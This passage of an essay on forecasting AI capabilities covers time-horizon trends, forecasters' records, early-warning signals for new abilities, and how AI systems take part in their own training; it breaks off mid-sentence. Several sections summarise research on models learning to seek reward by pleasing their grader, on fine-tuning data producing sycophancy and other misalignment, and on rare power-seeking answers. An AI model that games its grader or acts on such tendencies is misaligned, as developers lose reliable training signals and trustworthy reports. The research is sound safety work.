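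On a fourth measure, built from an unusual set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Models get only five attempts at those problems and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on them. The faster trend may therefore be specific to programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

Mistakes in the human completion times have little effect on the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalyzed the trend and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. The horizons themselves were much less certain. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the factor would be the same for old and new models, so the trend's slope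 wouldn't change. One important exception, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test, is that METR may have used stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and the trend too slow.

### One year on from Claude Mythos Preview

METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If the horizon doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year. That factor is about 11 for a doubling time of 105 days, which is close to the recent trend, and 3.3 for the original doubling time of seven months, or 212 days.

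| Horizon at the start | After a year, doubling every 105 days | After a year, doubling every 212 days |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 95 hours | 28 hours |
| 16 hours | 180 hours | 53 hours |
| 55 hours | 610 hours | 180 hours |

The forecasts range from less than one 40-hour working week to about fifteen. Uncertainty about the starting point accounts for more of this range than uncertainty about the rate. The top of METR's interval is 6.5 times the bottom, whereas the two rates give results that differ by a factor of 3.4. For a forecast two years ahead, the two rates would give results that differ by a factor of 11, so uncertainty about the rate would matter more.

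Two people predicted Mythos Preview's time horizon from its scores on other benchmarks. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026), published the day Anthropic announced the model, predicted 16 hours from the relation between combined scores and time horizons in earlier models. Todd used Anthropic's index and got about 40 hours. METR's central estimate matched Donahue's prediction, but both predictions fall within METR's interval, so the result is weak evidence that Donahue's method was better.

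By November, the faster rate looked closer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing reporting by The Information, says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months. GPT-6 Astra was in use by September, about five months after Mythos Preview. In five months, 16 hours would grow to 44 at the faster rate and 26 at the slower one. METR had changed its tasks again by then, so Mythos Preview might have scored differently on the new ones.

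### Why longer horizons are harder to measure

METR published that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and both kinds cause problems.

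Timing long tasks is expensive because METR has to pay several skilled people for days of work on each one. In January it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, an essay on METR's benchmark, predicts that building and timing tasks will get exponentially harder. It also predicts that the results will become less meaningful, because few jobs that take 16 hours or more are fully self-contained.

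The best models also failed too few tasks. Of the 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. With so few failures, the fitted curve gave only a rough estimate of the task length at which the model stops succeeding, and its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Cotra, who works at METR, suspects that the idea of a time horizon breaks down for very long tasks. A programmer fixing one bug has to keep the whole problem in mind, so splitting the work among several people would not help. But several people can share a month's work on a shopping website by building different parts. If nearly all long projects can be divided this way, a model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might complete projects of any length. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, partly because dividing up a six-month project well could itself take two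 months.

Open-ended tasks are hard to measure because no program can grade them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks require judgment, as does AI research, and a time horizon measured on programming problems gives little information about a model's judgment.

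In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) estimated models' time horizons from the ECI and compared them with internal figures for the same models, using data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied.

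Critics objected that some real requests may be impossible for anyone. If 15% of requests were impossible, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. On the curve for Opus 4.6 above, the horizon is an hour at 80% success but only five minutes at 94%. Impossible requests could explain much of the gap, but they would not by themselves explain why the internal horizon grew so slowly. Naam's comparison also relies on horizons inferred from another index, not on METR's measurements. The comparison is still a good reason not to read "a working week" as a week of an employee's ordinary work.

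### New abilities and changes of slope

A trend line can only forecast the quantity it plots. Someone following the time horizon in 2025 could have used it to predict that models would soon complete longer programming tasks, but not whether they would also find security flaws, persuade voters or design experiments. Adding more benchmarks to an index helps only with abilities that someone has thought to test. A forecaster can draw a line for a new ability only after several models have shown some of it.

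A change of slope also usually becomes visible only some time after it happens. If the doubling time fell from 212 days to 105, horizons after three months would be only about 35% longer than the old trend predicts. After a year they would be 3.4 times as long, which is roughly the ratio between the top of Mythos Preview's interval and its central estimate. Testing several new models would reveal the change sooner than testing one, but a company relying on the old trend might still lose months of preparation before noticing.

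One model above the trend line is weak evidence that the trend has changed. Todd considered four explanations for Mythos Preview's apparent lead. The first was chance, or Anthropic catching up after a period below the trend. The second was that Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of training compute, which it couldn't keep increasing at that rate. The third was that the model had learned general planning skills that help with tasks of every length, and the fourth was that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. Todd found the first two most plausible, but the faster progress would continue only under the last two.

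Whether a change appears can also depend on the success rate that a forecaster chooses. Readers discussing *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, noticed that Opus 4.6 was far above earlier models at 50% success but close to the existing trend line at 80%. The analysis estimated the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months and predicted a return to seven months during 2026 or 2027, on the grounds that companies had been scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base and could not do so for much longer. METR's November figures did not yet show this slowdown.

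### The record of human forecasters

Experts can account for factors such as the limits on reinforcement learning, but their recent record is mixed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Progress was underestimated most by the general public and by superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies had reached $100 billion by July. This error was partly about adoption, since revenue depends on how many customers use the models as well as on what the models can do.

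AI experts did better than superforecasters but also underestimated progress. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that their predictions for the next six months would have been fairly accurate as predictions for the next six to eighteen months. These leaders have an interest in optimism, but they also see new models before anyone else does.

Todd's own forecasts were too low as well. In March 2025 Todd correctly argued that four sources of progress would all continue: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computation at answer time, and better software for agents. But Todd expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94% by September.

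Cotra's forecast looked wrong sooner. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in March Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. If the best models were at about 40 hours in November, the first forecast was too low, but the revised one may turn out to be too high.

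Forecasters also disagree about much larger changes. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026 predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a great deal. Earlier, the author who expected this soonest had put the chance of it happening before 2029 at only 50%. The authors now put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had examined the same question a few days earlier.

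The researcher Ege Erdil was much more cautious in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

One outcome will not settle which forecaster had the better method, even though the two forecasts sound incompatible. If they give the same event probabilities of 20% and 50%, an observer who at first trusts both forecasters equally should change their view only modestly. If the event happens, the observer should be 71% confident that the forecaster who said 50% is the better one. If it doesn't, the observer should be 62% confident in the one who said 20%. The observer would also have to wait years for the outcome. METR's tests of judgment may be more useful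 in the meantime, because faster progress on them would be evidence against a long delay between solving checkable problems and automating research.

### Whether the misses ran in one direction

For this period, forecasters' errors clearly lean towards expecting too little progress. If the errors were random, about half of the forecasts would have been too high, but in Todd's comparison nearly everyone except company leaders was too low. Cotra's January forecast also underestimated progress, as did *METR Time Horizons* in predicting a slowdown, at least by November 2026.

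The evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. If ten forecasts were independent and each was equally likely to be too high or too low, all ten would be too low about once in a thousand times. But if all ten forecasters missed the same cause, such as the gains from reinforcement learning, their errors should count as one mistake. Scores on programming and mathematics tests have also risen together, so being wrong about both adds little evidence beyond being wrong about one.

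Some forecasts were accurate or too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports survey forecasts for several benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest of these errors was on Cybench, which tests cybersecurity, one of the abilities that most concern safety teams. The median forecast was 62%, and models reached 82%.

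In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) described an error in the opposite direction. Ryan Greenblatt had seen good reasons to think that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by then. Progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but there were no very large jumps, and models fell far short of eight hours. Greenblatt had treated an eight-hour horizon as a serious possibility, not a firm prediction, but anyone who had planned around it would have prepared too early.

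A forecaster could correct for the recent bias by moving every predicted date earlier, but that works only while the cause of the errors persists. Once many people have raised their forecasts, as Cotra and the AI Futures Project did in 2026, the same correction could make those forecasts too high. A safety team would be more sensible to prepare for the early end of a forecaster's range, because dangerous abilities do more harm when they arrive sooner than expected than when they arrive late.

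### AI models as forecasters

AI models might forecast better than people, since they can read far more research. In May 2026, Wu, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, using 4,760 scientific advances from eight disciplines, all published between January 2024 and March 2026. They asked six models whether an advance would happen, which method would achieve it and when it would appear. They measured each model's performance on advances that came after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

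The models were good at recognising the right method. GPT-5.4 chose correctly from four options 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But no model was right more than 53% of the time about whether an advance would happen at all, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. GPT-5.4 predicted that a finding about opioid drugs would appear in November 2029, when it had appeared in December 2025. Letting models search for earlier research improved their forecasts but did not remove the errors.

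All six models predicted dates that were too late on average, by 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and by about three years for the older GPT-4o. The human record is similar. Todd, for example, identified the sources of progress but failed to predict its speed. However, part of the models' error may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They included only advances that had happened by March 2026, which left out similar advances that were still to come. A model with a sensible spread of dates for all such advances would look too pessimistic when tested only on the early ones. The forecasts that Todd scored for fixed dates don't have this problem.

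AI models do better on ordinary news questions. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that the best AI forecasters would score about 31 on a scale where top professionals scored 36, and predicted that they would catch up in about six months. *FutureEval Spring Results* reported that professionals also beat the AI systems in a spring 2026 tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* claims that superforecasters also beat AI on another leaderboard, though the company sells their forecasts. The piece also notes that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term and have plenty of data, which favours AI. By contrast, forecasters have few past cases to learn from when predicting a new AI ability a year ahead.

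## Warning signs before an ability appears

Trend lines and scaling formulas extrapolate from scores, so they are little help in forecasting an ability on which every existing model scores zero. Researchers have looked for earlier evidence in the training data, inside partly trained models and in how easily a current model learns the task. Howe (2026) argues in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* that people had proposed many such warning signs but never scored them as forecasts.

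### What a forecast needs before anyone can score it

The forecaster first has to define the ability's arrival by choosing a test and a score. Howe learned to use a fixed score after an earlier definition, half of the best score a run ever reached, failed twice. In one case, an anomalously high score late in training raised the maximum, which changed the date assigned to an arrival that had already happened.

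Lead time is the time between the alarm and the ability's appearance. An alarm raised after the ability appears gets no credit, and a run that gains the ability without any alarm counts as a miss.

The false-alarm rate is the share of runs in which the ability never appears but the alarm still goes off, out of all runs in which the ability never appears. Researchers may have to create runs without the ability on purpose to measure this rate. Without such runs, a rule that sounds the alarm at step 100 of every run looks perfect.

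A forecast of timing should also come with an interval, such as "between steps 5,800 and 6,100", and a stated chance that the event will fall inside it. If that chance is 90%, about nine in ten new events should fall inside their intervals. The share that do is called coverage. Width matters too, because intervals can have high coverage but be too wide to be useful.

### Before training: reading the data

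Fine-tuning a model on data with a narrow flaw, such as bad advice on one subject, can make it misbehave much more widely. People often can't tell from reading the data whether this will happen. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict it before any training. They forecast how a model would tend to behave rather than what it would be able to do, but the problem is similar, because without a forecast a developer would find out only by testing the finished model.

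Each question in the benchmark specifies a model, a dataset and a failure mode, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The forecaster estimates the probability that training this model on this data would make the failure more common. The benchmark has more than 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes.

To find out which failures emerged, the researchers trained the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode. Every question had one misaligned option. The researchers counted a failure as having emerged if the model chose that option significantly more often than before training, and by a larger margin than harmless training data would produce. The forecasters had to predict results for the five most capable models and for datasets that had not been used to build the forecasting system. Failures emerged in about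 22% of these test cases.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods by how well they ranked the cases. The table gives the chance that a forecaster assigned a higher probability to a case in which the failure emerged than to one in which it didn't. Guessing would score 50%.

| Forecaster | Chance of ranking the two cases correctly |
|---|---|
| The target model, predicting its own behaviour | 45% |
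| Leading AI models, asked directly | 48% to 65% |
| An open model trained on the forecasting task | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four numerical signals | 79% |
| A simple formula combining the same four signals | 80% |

The formula uses four signals. The first is how often the failure emerged in earlier training runs, and the second is how often the model already chose the misaligned answers. For the other two, an AI auditor samples the dataset and writes a report on its flaws, and a second AI then scores how consistently the data pushes towards each failure. The third signal is the score for the failure being predicted, and the fourth is the highest score for any failure, which measures how strongly the data pushes towards misbehaviour in general. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked cases almost as well as the formula when it had the same signals, but its probabilities were much less accurate.

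The best method was right about 70% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes. Suppose it is right in 70% of the cases that go wrong and 70% of those that don't. If 220 of 1,000 cases go wrong, it would flag 154 of them along with 234 harmless ones, so only about 40% of its warnings would be correct. About 11% of the cases it didn't flag would still go wrong. A developer could use such a forecast to decide which datasets to examine first, but it isn't accurate enough to show which ones can be trusted.

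The forecasts may also depend too much on the multiple-choice test. When Chen and colleagues used the signals to remove suspect examples from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations, models trained on the rest usually chose fewer misaligned answers, but in longer simulated conversations the improvement was within the margin of error. These experiments all used fine-tuning on 1,000 written examples, so they give little evidence about reinforcement learning.

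### Which traits reinforcement learning spreads

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, made the study of future models its first priority in 2026 because, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. In December, van der Weij and colleagues published a mathematical framework for the problem in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The framework measures which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

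A simpler model from the same research programme, *Physics of RL*, shows why variety might matter. Suppose a model reasons about how to please its grader in a share p of its attempts at some task. Those attempts earn an average reward S, and its ordinary attempts earn L. The average reward is then

R = pS + (1 − p)L

and the pressure towards reasoning about the grader is proportional to p(1 − p)(S − L). If p is one in a thousand, this pressure is about 250 times weaker than if p is one half. A rare habit therefore barely grows at first, and may later spread quickly. Meanwhile the model is getting better at the task in the ordinary way, so L rises. If L catches up with S early enough, the habit never takes hold.

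When a model trains on many kinds of task, ordinary skill at one may not help with another. The habit of working out what the grader rewards can carry over, so training pressure toward that habit adds up across tasks. In simulations, the rarer the habit was at the start, the more varied the training had to be before it became dominant. A reader of the essay objected that arithmetic also carries over between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but it also suggests that the same reasoning might apply to useful general skills.

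The experimental evidence is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a test on four saved copies of OpenAI's o3, taken from early to late in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Researchers taught each copy that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later copies sided more with the grader. But vigji (2026) did not find this effect in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, which tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with public copies from before and after reinforcement learning.

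Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce the habit. That explanation fits the theory, but it came after the result. Using the theory to forecast would require measuring p, S, L and the carry-over between tasks early in a run, then predicting how common the habit would become.

Reinforcement learning may be regular enough to give early warning of new abilities. Yuchen et al. (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, used a short early part of a run to extrapolate the final change in a model's parameters. This made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. A developer could in principle build the extrapolated model and test it for dangerous abilities while the real run was still going. However, an average reasoning score is weak evidence of whether the extrapolated model would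 have the same rare skills as the fully trained one.

### A circuit that forms before the ability

Howe's study goes furthest in treating a warning sign as a forecast. It examines induction, the kind of copying that Baherwani and colleagues traced to two attention heads that work together. The head that attends to the previous token usually forms before the head that finds the token to copy. Howe used the formation of the previous-token head as the warning sign.

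Howe trained 30 small two-layer transformers, which differed only in their random seeds, on an artificial language in which some passages repeat. The ability counted as having appeared when a network's advantage in predicting repeated text reached a fixed threshold, roughly sevenfold in probability, on two measurements in a row.

The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the seed. A forecast based on the settings alone would have given the same step for all 30 networks. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared (range 825 to 1,125), and the networks set it off in almost exactly the same order as they learned to copy (rank correlation 0.977).

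A rule based on the training loss matched that correlation when Howe gave it the best threshold in hindsight. But its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one network the warning came after the jump, so the rule was detecting the jump as it happened. Howe therefore insists on reporting lead time together with correlation. The slight improvement in copying before the jump was not a useful warning either, because it had almost no relation to when the jump would come.

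To measure false alarms, Howe also trained 15 networks that could not learn induction. Ten were trained on the same language without repeated passages, and five had only one layer, which is too few for the two heads to work together. None set off the alarm.

Howe then used half of the 30 networks to set the width of the forecast interval and the other half to check it. The intervals were about 300 steps wide and were supposed to contain the event 90% of the time. They contained it in all 15 of the networks used for the check.

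### Blind tests and a trap

A rule that fits one set of networks may fail on the next, so Howe fixed every number in the rule and recorded it publicly before training new networks. With a wider network and less repetition in the text, the ability appeared within the predicted interval in 10 of 10 runs. With a new artificial language, it did so in 9 of 10. Neither test produced a false alarm, but each included only three runs in which the ability could not appear. A rule with a 50% false-alarm rate would have a one-in-eight chance of producing no false alarms in three such runs.

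Howe next built a language meant to break the rule. In the original language, a network gained little from attending to the previous token unless the text repeated. In the new one, the previous token helped predict the next one everywhere, so the previous-token head was useful on its own. The alarm went off in all ten runs in which induction was impossible. The circuit had formed, but it was no longer a sign that copying would follow.

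Howe fixed this by raising the alarm only when the head had formed and the network also showed a small improvement in copying at the same measurement. Neither sign was reliable alone in this language, but together they gave no false alarms in ten runs. The combined rule put ten successful networks in the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. It required some understanding of how the ability works, because someone had to know which two signs to combine.

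The fixed lead of 975 steps also turned out to be partly an accident of the settings. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event about 2.3 times as long, and so did halving the number of examples in each training step. What stayed roughly constant across 80 runs was a proportion, with the alarm coming about 84% of the way to the event. The revised rule is

t_event ≈ 1.19 × t_alarm

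with an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time. For an alarm at step 5,000, it gives a central forecast of step 5,950 and an interval from 5,550 to 6,800. This is about four times as wide as the old interval, but it still works when training runs faster or slower. In a further blind test with a new learning rate, it contained the event in 5 of 5 runs.

Howe counts no false alarms in 33 runs across all the tests, provided that each language gets the right version of the alarm. This is good evidence that the rule is not wildly unreliable, but weaker evidence that false alarms are rare, since a rule with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would produce none in 33 runs about 18% of the time.

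### How much of this would carry over to a large model

Howe also checked public language models from three families, Pythia and two generations of OLMo. In each family, the previous-token head appeared before the copying ability, so this order is not limited to tiny networks. One early checkpoint of OLMo-2 had the head but could not copy at all.

These checks could not show whether the alarm predicts when the ability will appear in an individual run, because Howe had only one run for each design. Baherwani and colleagues used Pythia models with ten random seeds for each size. Those models might allow a proper test if copies were saved often enough during training to show when both the circuit and the ability appeared.

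The larger obstacle is knowing what to look for. Researchers had worked out the mechanism of induction years earlier, but most dangerous abilities have no known precursor. Methods for explaining the inside of a model have also fallen behind what models can do, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). An ability as broad as hacking would probably share some of its circuits with harmless skills, so an alarm based on a shared circuit could fail as it did in the trap language.

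Howe could use a single consumer graphics card to train many networks that learn induction and others that can't, but a company doesn't have as many comparable runs. As Howe recommends, it could train smaller models without the data a dangerous ability needs and use them to look for false alarms, but the results might not hold for full-size models.

Even if the proportion held, the warning would be short. If a large run takes 90 days and the ability appears on day 60, the alarm would come around day 51. Nine days is enough time to move a model to a more secure environment, as OpenAI did with Astra, but not to fix every hospital's software.

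Howe's earlier experiments used networks that memorise their training examples and only much later learn the general rule, a delay that researchers call grokking. Under ordinary training, an alarm that combined several signals gave 10,400 steps of warning with few false alarms. When Howe changed the training method, the alarm's median warning fell to zero because the signals that had prevented false alarms no longer meant the same thing. A company would therefore have to recheck its alarm whenever it changed its training method.

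### How close a current model is to an ability

A developer can get more warning of a new ability by studying existing models. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on examples of a task that the models could not yet do. After fine-tuning, the jump in performance appeared in smaller models, and with more examples it appeared in even smaller ones.

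A forecaster can extrapolate from this. Suppose the ability appears in a small model given 10,000 examples, but only in a medium-sized model given 1,000 and only in a larger one given 100. Extending a curve through those points towards very few examples gives an estimate of how large a model must be to succeed unaided. In some cases, Snell and colleagues could predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

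If a developer quadrupled its training compute every year, a forecast that reached four times the current compute would give a year's notice, far more than a precursor within a single run could. But fourfold is small compared with the 30- to 50-fold gap in compute over which the exam scores reported by Wei and colleagues jumped. The method also assumes that the next model differs mainly in scale. With a new reinforcement learning technique, the ability could appear earlier than forecast.

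Any test that trains the model is ambiguous, because a fine-tuned model that succeeds may have been close to the ability already or may have learned the task from the examples. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this ambiguity in *Probe with Participation Trophies* by giving rewards at random. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so if the model still improves, it can't have learned the correct answers from the rewards.

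Mao and colleagues use the term reachability for the performance a model can attain from its present state within a fixed training budget. Models with the same test score can have different reachability. Two saved copies of an OLMo model each solved 3.5% of a set of artificial arithmetic problems. After the same training with rewards for correct answers, the best run from one copy reached 8.5%, and the best run from the other reached 55%.

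The researchers found three phases in OLMo-2's development when they tested random rewards. Early in pretraining, the model hardly improved even when they rewarded correct answers. Later, rewarding correct answers worked, but random rewards did little. After the model moved to a second stage of pretraining, with more carefully selected data, some runs improved a great deal with random rewards alone.

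One experiment gave two copies of the model, one from just before the change of data and one from just after, the same written answers and the same random rewards. When the earlier copy had written the answers, the later copy improved from 13.5% to as much as 80%, while the earlier copy improved from 2.5% to at most 9.5%. The difference must therefore have come from the models.

A further experiment shows that the training does not need real questions. The researchers replaced the arithmetic questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Apparently the instruction was enough to bring out mathematical behaviour that chance rewards could then strengthen.

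These results are from the best runs, and the averages were much lower. In the experiment with identical answers, the later copy gained only 4.5 percentage points on average over 16 runs. Picking out the best run also requires knowing the correct answers, so the selection reintroduces some information about correctness. The average gain would be a fairer measure of how close the ability is. A safety team might still care about the best run, because a person who wants a dangerous ability can also try many times.

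Snell and colleagues' method estimates the scale at which an ability will appear. The random-reward test so far only ranks models by how close they are to having the ability, without predicting when they will have it. Both also help with the elicitation gap, since anyone who can fine-tune a model may already be able to bring out an ability that needs only a little training.

### From small tests to mass use

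A behaviour can also appear for the first time because a model has more users. If a developer tries 1,000 queries and sees no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, a billion queries would produce about three million dangerous answers.

Jones and colleagues (2025) proposed a way round this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimated, for each test query, the probability that the model would respond with the behaviour in question. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but some queries are much riskier than others. The riskiest query in a sample becomes riskier as the sample grows, and Jones and colleagues found that it does so in a regular way. If p_max is the probability for the riskiest of n queries, then approximately

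−log p_max = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that the forecaster fits to the small test. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-a-billion chance. The exponent of ten has shrunk by a quarter, from 12 to 9, and the formula makes it shrink by another quarter with every further tenfold increase:

| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one produces the behaviour |
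|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a trillion |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 10,000 | 1 in 5.6 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 115,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 6,300 |

A developer who read only the answers to the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly see nothing wrong, even though the probabilities behind those answers already show the danger growing. Jones and colleagues successfully forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

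The method works only if the test queries resemble those users will send. Attackers refine promising prompts rather than choosing queries at random, so the real risk could rise faster than the formula predicts. A popular service also handles far more than 1,000 times as many queries as a small test, which takes the forecast beyond the range Jones and colleagues checked.

### The need to name the ability first

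All these forecasters had to know what they were forecasting. Howe chose induction and a circuit that precedes it. Snell and colleagues needed examples of the task, Mao and colleagues needed problems with known answers, and Jones and colleagues needed to recognise the behaviour when it occurred.

In the grokking experiments, Howe tried a probe that looked for general changes inside a network and needed no labelled examples of the ability. It seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms on fresh runs. It turned out to be responding largely to changes Howe had made to the training, not to the approach of the ability.

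Chen and colleagues suggest forecasting whether a dataset will cause any misbehaviour at all. Their measure of a dataset's general push towards misbehaviour is a promising start, because it had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failures that emerged. But they calculate it from scores for failures already on their list, so they propose leaving some failures out when building the forecaster and testing whether it still flags the datasets that cause them.

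Having to name an ability before testing for it is a small obstacle for hacking, since OpenAI had defined levels of cyber capability before it trained Astra. It matters more for abilities like the one Ganguli and colleagues found when they asked a language model which defendants would reoffend. A developer could have run every test described here and missed that ability if nobody had thought to test for it.

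## How AI systems take part in their own training

The forecasting methods described so far mostly assume that people choose what a model trains on and decide which results count as better. AI systems now do part of both jobs. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on such systems in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. They argue that every self-improvement loop replaces human judgment with some other signal, and that the loop can improve the system only as far as that signal is reliable.

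The survey ranks training signals by reliability. A proof checker comes first because it never accepts an invalid proof. Running a program against tests comes second, since a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. An AI judge's opinion comes third, and a model's confidence in its own answer comes last. Systems with better signals have generally improved more, though the survey presents this as a pattern in the literature, not a measured law.

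### Self-play

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It was given only the rules and began by making random moves. In each position, a neural network suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning, and a search program then explored the likely continuations. The search usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion, so training adjusted the network to match the search's choices and to predict the final result of the game. A better network made the search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

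AlphaZero's training signal was the result of each game, which the rules determine unambiguously. As with Deep Blue, it could do nothing except play, and an observer could expect it to win but not predict its moves.

### Learning from answers that a computer can check

The nearest equivalent for language models is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model attempts each problem several times, and a program compares each reward with the group's average:

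A = (r − μ)/σ

Here, r is the reward for one attempt, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. A sets how strongly training pushes the model towards that attempt, or away from it if A is negative. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, A is +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

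A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has only a 1.6% chance of at least one success in a group of 16 attempts. If it solves the problem once in fifty attempts, the chance is 28%. Progress on a hard problem can therefore be very slow until the model succeeds now and then, and much faster afterwards. This is one way an ability can appear suddenly even though the reward never changes.

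A model can get worse during training even when its answers are checked reliably. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes an experiment in which a model learned to program from real pass-or-fail tests. The share of problems it solved on the first attempt rose and then collapsed within a single run, sometimes almost to zero. A developer who tested only the last saved copy could miss abilities that an earlier copy had.

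### Whether training creates abilities or brings them out

If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a model already has, a safety team can find the trained model's limits in advance by letting the model try each problem many times before training. This test gives no upper limit if the training creates new abilities.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a model already has. They compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva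 mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

Lucky guesses don't explain the original model's success. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Guessing is also very unlikely to work in programming, where the code has to pass every test. They concluded that the training made good reasoning more frequent but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Distillation, by contrast, gave models new ways of reasoning, which came from a larger model.

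These results are convincing for the models tested, but nobody knows exactly what such models saw in pretraining. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by inventing a small language and training a transformer on it from scratch. The language has 20 symbols and rules for replacing one symbol with a string, or a string with one symbol. In pretraining, the model saw long chains of single replacements. It then had to reduce a string to the symbol the string had come from, and earned a reward only for a properly formatted answer that ended with the right symbol.

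The hardest problems needed more steps than the model had room to write, so it had to find shortcuts. If the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", for example, "bae" can become "a" in a single step. The pretraining data contained no shortcuts of this kind. The table gives the share of problems that the model solved before reinforcement learning, with 16 problems at each level:

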